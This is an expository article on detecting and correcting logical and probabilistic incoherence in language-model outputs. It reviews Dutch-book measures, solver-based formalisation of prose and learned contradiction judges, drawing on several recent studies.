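Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. They show that this profit equals the smallest ε such that changing each stated probability by at most ε can make the set coherent. In the example, the bettor gains 0.10 on two bets of one unit, or 0.05 per unit, and changing each probability by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45, which are coherent.

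Comparing probabilities in pairs can miss incoherence, just as comparing ordering claims in pairs can miss a cycle. One model in the study gave a 40% probability that a stock's return would fall in a range just below zero, 38.33% that it would fall in a range just above zero, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. Any two of these could be right together. But the first two add up to 78.33%, not 81.67%, so someone betting against the model at these probabilities could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

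Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 stock-date pairs, with a separate prompt for each event. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant notes in the prompt, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, raised GPT-OSS-120B's average profit up to tenfold.

### Coherence and accuracy

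A coherent forecaster can still be very inaccurate, for example if it is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) therefore tested whether more coherent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

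Their measure of incoherence is also a guaranteed profit, but under different betting rules. A trader who changes an event's price from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. If the forecaster gives A the probability p and not-A the probability q, the best the trader can guarantee is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total of 1 by 0.10, but the profit is almost six times as large because these scoring rules penalize errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

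They tested ten relations on questions from two forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles. The failure rates below are for OpenAI's o1-mini on the platform questions. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Relation | o1-mini failed | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
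| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewordings get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
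| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the rule that P(A or B) equals P(A) plus P(B and not A), and the two rules that multiply probabilities. The two multiplication rules have the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions, perhaps because a forecaster cannot pass them by staying close to 50%.

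Across all ten checks together, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier scores was 0.62 for platform questions and 0.49 for news questions. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, which weakens this evidence. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar later found a correlation of 0.91 between their 15 models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy, although the Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

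Making forecasts coherent afterwards guarantees some improvement in their total accuracy, but an individual forecast can get worse. Suppose we change the probabilities of A and not-A from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if A happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it does not. But if A happens, the forecast for A is less accurate than before, because it was lowered from 0.60 to 0.55.

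Paleka and colleagues tried a correction of this kind on GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program generated related questions, found the coherent probabilities that the best trader would choose, and kept only the corrected answer to the original question. The correction made forecasts more coherent on the relations it used, but did not reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other relations.

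A better correction needs a reason to trust one forecast more than another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent values improved its Brier score by 2.8%. A second model, trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind each one, improved the score by 9.3% and reduced different kinds of incoherence by 82% to 90%.

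### An author who expects mistakes

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a problem with requiring plain statements to be consistent. An author stands by every claim in a book but admits in the preface that the book contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the author should expect at least one mistake. But the 100 claims and the statement "At least one of these claims is false" cannot all be true, even though any 100 of these 101 statements could be. A monitor that enforced consistency would have to block the preface, even though it is probably true.

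The author could instead write "Some of these claims are probably false." This avoids the contradiction, because the statement can be true even if the book has no mistakes. But in a book with 459 claims, the probability that at least one is false is just over 99%. An author who asserts everything that is at least 99% likely must then also assert that at least one claim is false, which contradicts the claims taken together. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and that "A and B" does not reliably follow from A and B when the conclusions are uncertain.

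Stating probabilities removes the conflict. A book can coherently include both "Each claim is 99% likely" and "There is a 37% chance that all 100 are true."

But readers often need plain statements. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together has to decide whether to take them. If readers treat every 99% as a yes, they end up with the contradictory set themselves. If they keep the numbers, they have to work out how likely several claims are to all be true, which the separate probabilities do not determine. Unless we assume the 100 claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true could be anything from 0% to 99%.

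As a compromise, a model can assert only statements that meet a minimum probability and otherwise answer "I cannot say". In a contradictory set of k statements, at least one is false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and at least one statement has a probability of 1/k or more of being false. If a model has coherent probabilities and asserts only what is at least 99% likely, it can therefore never assert a contradictory set of fewer than 100 statements. For cycles of three statements, a minimum just above two thirds is enough.

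The guarantee weakens gradually if the probabilities are slightly incoherent. If changing each one by at most 0.01 would make them coherent, the smallest contradictory set the model can assert has 50 statements instead of 100.

### Goldstein's argument

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that the way language models choose words guarantees incoherence. When asked how likely an event is, a model gives a likely continuation of the text, such as "30%", rather than its degree of belief in the event. Goldstein argues that the two differ.

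In his main example, A and B cannot both happen, and the model considers three hypotheses about their probabilities.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Greedy answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "30%" for A and "40%" for B, because hypothesis 1 has the most weight. It answers "30%" for "A or B", because the other two hypotheses both give 30% and their combined weight is 0.6. If it bets at these prices on tickets that pay $100, it buys A for $30 and B for $40, and sells "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. Sampling makes the answers even less coherent, because the model may use a different hypothesis each time.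 A person with the same uncertainty could report the weighted averages, which are coherent.

Goldstein constructs a similar example for choices, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A majority vote can produce the same cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. A model with these preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with, so Goldstein suggests that people could use these trades to take resources away from a hostile AI system.

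The argument assumes we ask each question in a separate conversation. Goldstein accepts that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers, and the evidence supports this. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasts. When they asked each question in a new conversation, for almost every combination of model and violation type, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set out of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one prompt. Goldstein's result therefore concerns consistency across runs, and an AI system that kept a record of its trades could avoid the losses.

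He also assumes that the model's token probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that those for all three questions come from a single view of how likely each hypothesis is. Under this assumption, the example's answers are incoherent only if the model is quite uncertain about which number to write. If hypothesis 1 had a weight of 0.6, greedy decoding would follow it every time, and the answers would be coherent.

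Goldstein expects this uncertainty because training text contains many different answers and because training discourages extreme predictions. But models can still make extreme predictions, and can be almost certain of the next token after "2 + 2 =". GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number in all five attempts for 95% of the questions about stocks, so it was rarely very uncertain about what to write. Its forecasts were still incoherent, mainly because its stable answers to different questions were inconsistent with each other. Goldstein's conclusion was right about this model, but his argument does not explain the model's incoherence.

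### Calculating before answering

The model in Goldstein's example writes a number immediately after the question. A model that reasons first could instead list the three hypotheses, calculate 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and then write "21%" with near certainty, while still predicting one token at a time. If it used the same hypotheses and weights in two other conversations, it would answer 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", and the three answers would be coherent. Goldstein considers the possibility that token probabilities are nearly certain because an earlier stage has handled the uncertainty, but he argues that training works against this. He does not discuss a model that carries out the earlier stage in writing.

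Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, all of which reasoned before answering. Each item described some records, for example how often several news sources had been right in the past. In separate prompts, Potash asked for the probability of an event X, the probability of each possible explanation z, and the probability of X given each z. The answers should satisfy

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X given z).

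Ten of the simpler items included every number a model needed. On these, each model's direct answers differed from the sum by at most 0.055 in log-odds on average, or about 1.4 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average difference was zero to three decimal places. Another 20 items also included every number, but asked about a claim made up of several smaller claims. On these, the average difference was 0.012 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.376 for Claude Haiku 5.5. So the best models were coherent, or nearly so, across separate conversations, which should not happen if predicting the next word made incoherence inevitable.

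The differences were larger when the same kinds of items used words such as "usually" and the models had to choose their own numbers. On the hardest group, the differences averaged 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Calculating correctly doesn't help much if a model starts from different numbers each time. Potash also worded the same question in three ways, and the wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

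The direct answers were also less accurate when they differed more from the sum, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 within each model. A large difference can therefore help identify an unreliable forecast before anyone knows the outcome, but it does not reliably show whether to trust the direct answer or the sum.

Software could store probabilities so that a model uses the same numbers every time, as it can with an ordered list. It would keep one probability for each possible combination of events, add up the relevant ones to calculate each forecast, and insert the result directly into the text. Filbry and colleagues also recommend keeping an explicit record of a model's beliefs across conversations. A table of all combinations of n yes-or-no events has up to 2ⁿ entries, so storing it in full is practical only for small groups of related questions.

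## Translating prose into logic and running a solver

Probabilities and claims about order are easy to compare because they come in a fixed form. To check ordinary prose, software first has to work out what each sentence means and translate it into a formula that a logic solver can read. This translation is called *formalisation*. The solver then looks for a situation in which all the formulas are true. If it proves that there is none, the formulas contradict each other.

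Suppose a model writes this paragraph:

> Ada is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than his brother Cal. Their coach says that Cal is taller than Ada. In 2020, Cal was the tallest of the three. If he were still taller than Ada, he would play in goal. Cal is tall for his age, and Ben is short for his. Ada can walk upright through the changing-room door, but Ben's brother has to duck.

The first and last sentences contradict each other, and the sentences between them are harmless. A program can find the contradiction in six steps.

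1. Find the assertions. The model asserts that Ada is taller than Ben. It does not assert that Cal is taller than Ada, because it only reports the coach's opinion.
2. Resolve names and pronouns. "Ben's brother" is Cal.
3. Translate the assertions into formulas, such as Taller(ada, ben), Taller(ben, cal), Upright(ada) and Ducks(cal).
4. Add background facts. "Taller than" is transitive, nobody is taller than themselves, and anyone who has to duck under a door is taller than anyone who can walk through it upright.
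5. Run the solver. The door fact gives Taller(cal, ada), the first sentence gives Taller(ada, cal), and together they make Ada taller than herself.
6. Report the statements that clash.

For the last step, solvers can return a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a contradictory set that becomes consistent if we remove any one member. Here it consists of the four formulas in step 3 and the three background facts. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that such a subset identifies the responsible assertions instead of only showing that something is wrong. For example, if five reports of an accident give different casualty counts, the subset can identify two that cannot both be true.

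### Sentences that are easy to mistranslate

A careless translation can create a contradiction that is not in the text, or lose one that is.

| Text | Careless translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Their coach says that Cal is taller than Ada | Cal is taller than Ada | False alarm |
| In 2020, Cal was the tallest | Cal is the tallest | False alarm |
| If he were still taller than Ada, he would play in goal | Cal is taller than Ada and plays in goal | False alarm |
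| Cal is tall for his age, and Ben is short for his | Cal is tall, and Ben is short | False alarm, since Ben is taller than Cal |
| Ben's brother has to duck | Some fourth person has to duck | Missed contradiction |

Deleting everything that follows "says that" would not solve the problem of quotation, because a model can assert a claim while reporting that someone else believes it. If the model had written "Their coach has noticed that Cal is taller than Ada", it would have asserted that Cal is taller. It would also have asserted this if it had reported the coach's opinion and then concluded "so Cal should play in goal".

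Translating conditionals requires a different "if" from the one in the logic most solvers use, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If Cal is shorter than Ada, then "If Cal were taller than Ada, he would play in goal" and "If Cal were taller than Ada, he would not play in goal" are both true in that logic, though most readers would say they contradict each other.

Claims about different times need dates, as in Taller(cal, ada, 2020), but writers often leave the dates out. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted way to formalise the period that a claim such as "unemployment is falling" covers. Even a dated claim such as "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025" doesn't specify the population, the measure or the revision of the data.

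A hedge weakens a claim without removing it. If the model had written that Ben's brother *probably* has to duck, dropping the word "probably" would cause a false alarm. Dropping the whole sentence would hide a real tension, because nobody can coherently be certain that Ada is taller than Cal and also think that Cal is probably taller. The formulas need probabilities to represent the hedged claim.

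Retractions are difficult because the software has to work out how much the model has withdrawn. "I was wrong about the door" might concern Ada, Cal or both. This matters only if retracted claims no longer count, in which case the software must delete the right formulas and anything it has derived from them.

Vague words usually depend on a comparison that the text leaves implicit. "Tall for his age" compares Cal with other children his age, so a child who counts as tall can be shorter than an older child who counts as short. Readers also infer more than a sentence implies. "Some of the players had to duck" suggests that others did not, but a solver will accept it alongside "All of the players had to duck" because the two are logically compatible.

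### Cycles that can be true

A program that reported every cycle of comparisons as a contradiction would also raise false alarms. "At least as tall as" allows a cycle, and so does "west of", because the Earth is round. If we take the shorter way round, Tokyo is west of Los Angeles, Los Angeles is west of London, and London is west of Tokyo. The three distances are about 102, 118 and 140 degrees of longitude, which add up to a full circle. But among cities in the mainland United States, a cycle of "west of" claims is always a contradiction.

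"Beats" can also cycle, and not only by chance. Suppose three dice each have three different numbers, with each number on two faces. The die with 2, 4 and 9 beats the die with 1, 6 and 8 with probability 5/9. That die beats the one with 3, 5 and 7 with the same probability, and the die with 3, 5 and 7 beats the first die, also with probability 5/9. Majority preferences can cycle too, as in the vote on the three friends' heights.

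In a solver, "Taller" and "Beats" are labels whose only meaning comes from the background facts supplied with them. Unless those facts include that "taller than" is transitive, the solver will accept that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Cal, and Cal is taller than Ann. Wrongly including the same rule for "beats" makes it reject a true description of the dice. "Better than" may need different background facts in different sentences, because the standard of comparison can change.

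### Premises that the text leaves out

The sentence about the door contradicts the opening only if we add a fact that the paragraph does not state. The system in *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) looks for such facts. It checks each step of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A language model translates the step into a formula, and a solver tests whether the earlier statements imply or contradict it. If they do neither, the language model suggests premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The solver keeps those that are consistent with the earlier statements and tests whether the step now follows. The system labels a step that fails as contradictory, ungrounded or untranslatable.

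In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the next step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step follows. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had been that Charlie was at most 15, the system would have found a contradiction with this premise. But the premise implies only that Charlie is at most 18, which is consistent with his being at most 15. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one. Without that limit, the false step is ungrounded but doesn't contradict the premises.

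Supplying premises makes many more texts checkable. Feng and colleagues tested reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. Adding premises raised the share of reasoning that passed from 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, respectively, to 45.2%, 25.3% and 15.2%. These rates are still low, partly because every step has to follow from the premises, which is a stricter requirement than consistency. When the reasoning passed, the final answer was right in 94.1%, 84.3% and 87.0% of cases, compared with 75.8%, 81.4% and 80.0% overall.

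However, a second language model judged 7% to 16% of the common-sense premises unacceptable. A bad premise can make a false step appear to follow, or make consistent statements appear contradictory. Even the fact about the door has exceptions, since Cal might have to duck if he is carrying a goalpost. A useful report of a contradiction therefore includes the premises it depends on, so that a person can reject them.

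### What the solver's answer guarantees

If the solver finds a situation that makes all the formulas and background facts true, it has proved that the formulas are consistent. This proof applies to the text only if the translation is faithful, covers every assertion and includes all the relevant background facts. Kekatos and colleagues write that the guarantee "attaches to the formula it was given, not to the sentence" that a person wrote. If the translation contains an unnoticed error, the result is what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than having no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that an ordinary prediction would not. Among the 121 works they reviewed, they found no study that measured how often this happens in fact-checking.

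An imperfect translation can still be useful, but it matters whether its errors make a statement stronger or weaker. "Ben is as tall as Cal" can mean that Ben is exactly as tall or at least as tall. The first reading is stronger because it implies the second. If the text also states that Ben is taller than Cal, only the stronger reading contradicts it.

With the right background facts, two rules hold in general:

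- If each formula implies its sentence and the formulas are consistent, the text is consistent.
- If each sentence implies its formula and the formulas are contradictory, the text is contradictory.

Software could translate an ambiguous text twice, once with the strongest plausible formulas and once with the weakest. If the strong formulas are consistent, so is the text, because any situation that makes them true also makes the sentences true. If the weak formulas are contradictory, so is the text, because any situation that made all the sentences true would also make those formulas true. Otherwise, whether the text is consistent depends on what the writer meant.

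### Checking text against written rules

Formalisation is easier if people choose the vocabulary and the background facts in advance. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, let experts write rules such as

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x),

which represents a Singapore regulation against chewing gum on railway premises. Each term comes with a description in ordinary language. A language model reads the text and marks each term as true, false or unknown for each person or object. The system, RvLLM, then applies the rules repeatedly and looks for contradictions.

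RvLLM can also ask the model about statements it has derived. If a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, RvLLM applies the rule that multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves their order, and derives that 151.2 is greater than 152. It then asks the model whether this is true, and a "no" exposes the contradiction. In a test with 100 comparisons per model, this caught nearly all wrong answers from the models that could translate the questions into logic. It also raised false alarms: for one version of Qwen 2.5, seven of the ten alarms were for correct answers. A smaller version could not translate any of the questions.

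A researcher spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 railway regulations. Zhang and colleagues then gave 13 models about 300 short scenarios and asked whether anyone had broken a rule. Counting a violation if either the model or RvLLM reported one raised the share of violations found by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved most, from 37.0% to 87.2%, but false alarms rose from none to 17.4% of the harmless scenarios. The rules were the same for every model, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to misreadings of the text.

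*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks, a service Amazon sells. A language model first turns a company's policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a solver checks them against the rules and returns one of four main verdicts.

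| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the conclusion is false |
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false |

The service tests for "Impossible" first. Contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so without this test it could approve any answer at all.

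In one example, a pensioner asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The solver found that the answer depends on a detail of the policy. The visit costs $35.75 with the ordinary discount, but about $35.34 with $15 of park credit, which can be bought for $9. The correct verdict is therefore "Satisfiable", but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

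An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers about policy documents, three times each. The correct verdict was "Valid" in 1,131 of the 1,689 decisions.

| Translations that must agree | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were correct | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Two of three | 191 | 14 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
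| All three | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 99.4% |

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among *all* decisions. They acknowledge that a service that never approved anything would score 100%, so they also report that the strictest version approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. Amazon says publicly that the service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%" (All Things Distributed, *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, 2026). In this test, 94.4% of approved answers were correct, though a customer might take Amazon's statement to mean that 99% would be.

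Correcting the rules by hand can help a lot. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of work raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none out of 18, although the people making the corrections had already seen about two thirds of the test cases. One problem they fixed was a false contradiction. The policy first denies a refund to anyone who did not travel although the flight operated, and later grants one to passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. People read the later passage as an exception, but the software had translated both passages as rules without exceptions. Together, those rules implied that an airline could never turn away a passenger from a flight that operated.

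### Checking the translation

In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), Raza and Milic-Frayling test translations on concrete cases. In one of their puzzles, the technician Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A language model might mistranslate this as "There is some type of machine that they do not both repair." To catch such errors, their method, Semantic Self-Verification, prompts the model for one example that obeys the original sentence and one that breaks it. In the example that breaks it, Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions. The solver finds that the faulty formula allows this, so the translation fails and the model tries again.

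With GPT-4, this method solved 71.3% of a set of law-school admission puzzles, compared with 43% for the best earlier system. It marked 50 of the puzzles (21.7%) as verified, and all 50 answers were correct after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected mistakes in the answer key. By the calculation for clean samples, 50 correct answers show only that the error rate is below about 6%. Across all five sets of puzzles, about 1,000 verified answers were correct, which lowers the limit to roughly 0.3% for text of this kind. All the rules in these puzzles are explicit, which is not true of most prose.

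The method fails if the translation and the examples contain the same error. GPT-3.5 translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both, so the two agreed and the wrong answer passed. In another case it treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and neither example showed the difference.

Translating a sentence several times has the same weakness. With one translation, Amazon's service wrongly approved 4.8% of the claims it should have rejected. If three translations went wrong independently at this rate, all three would approve the same bad claim about once in 8,800 cases, so we would expect no wrong approvals among 558 such claims, but there were ten. This may be partly because all three translations rely on the same set of rules, so one mistake in the rules can affect all of them. Language models may also share tendencies, such as choosing the same reading of an ambiguous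 phrase.

Disagreement between translations is more informative than agreement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a solver to compare repeated translations of a requirement, and treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the sentence has more than one plausible reading. The solver can then produce a situation in which one translation is true and another false, which helps the requirement's author decide which reading to keep. However, the check misses the ambiguity if every translation uses the same reading.

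*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a different kind of check, which is less likely to repeat the translator's mistakes. It derives the possible readings of a sentence by fixed linguistic rules and accepts a language model's formula only if it is equivalent to one of them. It abstains if the check is inconclusive. An accepted formula is guaranteed to express a legitimate reading, assuming every reading the rules produce is legitimate, but that reading may not be the one the author intended. For example, "Everyone admires someone" can mean that everyone admires the same person or that each person admires someone, possibly a different person in each case. The check could accept a formula for either reading.

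*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) looks for a formula that implies the original sentence, or one that the sentence implies, even if the formula is too strong or too weak to be an exact translation. A language model proposes several translations, and a solver orders them from stronger to weaker. To find a formula that implies the sentence, the method compares a strong candidate with a weaker one and asks a language model only about the cases where they differ. For "Ben is as tall as Cal", the candidates might be "exactly as tall" and "at least as tall", and the question is whether the sentence would still be true if Ben were taller than Cal. If the model wrongly answers no, the method keeps a formula that is stronger than necessary but still implies the sentence. Only a wrong yes can make the result unsafe, because the method may then accept a formula that doesn't imply the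 sentence.

Experts judged the results for 20 security requirements at Amazon. The method chose a safe formula for all 20, while picking the most common translation gave an unsafe formula for five. When the same language model judged whole formulas instead of the differences between them, the result was also unsafe for five requirements, and for six more the model rejected every candidate. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Among 152 further requirements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they may have missed others because they only inspected cases that another model had flagged.

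### Letting the model write the proof

Another approach has the model write part of its reasoning directly in a formal language. LogicGuide, which Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early example. The model stated its assumptions formally, and constrained decoding allowed only inferences that a logic program had found valid, but the assumptions could still misrepresent the original text.

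*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write such proofs. The system translates the facts and rules of a problem into the proof language Lean. The model then tries to prove a statement, tries to prove its negation, and considers whether the premises leave the question open. Lean checks both proofs, and the model receives a separate reward for each part. When answering new questions, the trained model can use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times. Averaged over six benchmarks, the three trained models beat the strongest earlier methods by 1.8% to 6.4%.

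VeriLogic is designed for correct reasoning and does not search for contradictions. But if Lean accepted proofs of both a statement and its negation, the translated premises would have to be contradictory. Whether the original text was also contradictory would again depend on the accuracy of the translation.

### After the solver finds a contradiction

A monitor can hold back each sentence until the solver has checked it, and *block* any sentence that completes a contradiction. If the translation is right, the reader never sees a contradictory text. Like masking, blocking may remove a true sentence because it contradicts an earlier false one. Checking also adds a delay, which averages 5 to 15 seconds per answer in Amazon's service. In richer logical languages, some checks may never finish.

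Alternatively, the software can show the model the clashing statements and ask it to repair them. When Feng and colleagues did this, the share of reasoning that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on the logic puzzles, from 25.3% to 33.4% on the biomedical questions and from 15.2% to 25.2% on tax law. The share of correct final answers hardly changed, falling by 1.7 percentage points on the puzzles and rising by 0.6 on the biomedical questions and 1.4 on tax law.

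Amazon's service had a similar effect on answers about the policies of six businesses. Three rounds of revision raised the share it judged valid from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, 83% of the answers first judged "Invalid" became valid, but none of those first judged "Impossible" did. Rewriting an answer helps little if the mistake is in the translated rules, as it was for the airline.

The software can also keep reasoning from contradictory statements by using a paraconsistent logic. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. For example, "Ada is taller than Cal" implies "Ada is taller than Cal or Ben is a dentist." If Ada is also not taller than Cal, then Ben must be a dentist. Paraconsistent logics block this kind of inference.

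*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) combines such a logic with a language model. For each simple claim, the model answers separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The claim can therefore end up supported, refuted, both or neither. In tests, six models from 2024 and 2025 both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers they judged, which is a contradiction. Excluding every claim without a clear result raised accuracy but left only 50% to 59% of the claims.

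Allen and colleagues also tried the method on medication safety. From 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs, their program derived 712 further statements and found 92 contradictions. In 25 of them, a rule implied that an opioid was not addictive, but GPT-4o classified it as addictive. Another 11 concerned the safety of beta-blockers for people with asthma. The program could still use the statements that were not in dispute.

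Allen and colleagues deliberately included false rules, and each contradiction was between a statement in the collection and GPT-4o's judgement of it. The number 92 therefore does not measure how often language models or medical databases contradict themselves. The result shows that the program can find planted errors and keep working.

A paraconsistent logic keeps a contradiction from implying every other statement, but a model that asserts both sides still contradicts itself. To prevent this, the software could let the model assert only statements that belong to no minimal unsatisfiable subset. If the background facts are consistent, these statements must be too, because any inconsistent set of statements would contain such a subset. In the paragraph about Ada, Ben and Cal, this rule would remove both comparisons in the first sentence and both halves of the last one, even though a single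 mistake may have caused the contradiction. It would keep the remark about who is tall for his age.

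## Judging sets of sentences without translating them

A learned judge is a model that reads a set of sentences and estimates whether they can all be true. Unlike a solver, it doesn't need the sentences translated first. It accepts any text, including hedges and vague words, but its estimate is not a proof.

### Classifying pairs

The oldest judges of this kind are *entailment classifiers*, which label a pair of sentences according to whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "Ada is taller than Ben" entails "Ben is shorter than Ada", contradicts "Ben is taller than Ada" and is neutral towards "Ben is taller than Cal". Most research on detecting inconsistency has used this format, according to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), which cites Dagan et al. (2005) and Bowman et al.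 (2015).

Mitchell and colleagues introduced ConCoRD in 2022, which used an entailment classifier to repair a model's answers. As *LogiConBench* describes it, ConCoRD combines the model's own predictions with the classifier's outputs for pairs of sentences and passes both to a weighted MaxSAT solver. Each constraint has a weight, and the solver looks for the answers that satisfy the greatest total weight.

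Suppose a model answers that Rex is a dog, with weight 0.9, and that Rex is not a mammal, with weight 0.6. The classifier predicts, with weight 0.95, that being a dog entails being a mammal. These three claims cannot all be true. The second answer has the lowest weight, so the solver changes it to "Rex is a mammal". ConCoRD improved results on benchmarks of questions about text and images.

However, the solver knows only what the classifier tells it about pairs, so it leaves a circle of three height claims in place.

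### False alarms in long texts

A text of 100 sentences contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, it raises about 50 false alarms in a text with no contradictions. If the text has one real contradiction and the classifier finds it, only about one alarm in 50 is real. Assuming independent errors, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for a consistent text to have a 95% chance of raising no alarms. Checking triples as well would catch more kinds of contradiction, but the text contains 161,700 triples, so a 1% error rate would add about 1,600 false alarms.

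One way to cope is to tolerate some flagged pairs. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, found that their pairwise judges did best when they accepted sets with up to roughly 20% to 40% of pairs flagged. Their sets were small. In a text of 100 sentences, a 20% tolerance would allow 990 of the 4,950 pairs to be flagged, although a real contradiction may involve only one.

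It is better to judge fewer pairs. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searches for contradictions in organisations' written policies. One local government's policies contained 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce some 15,000 false alarms. For each clause, a language model writes a sentence explaining what the clause does and whom it concerns, then invents a clause that would contradict it. The system retrieves the 25 clauses closest in meaning to these texts, which leaves about 31,000 pairs. GPT-5 mini screens these pairs and keeps any that might be contradictions. A final check re-examines each remaining pair along with the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair.

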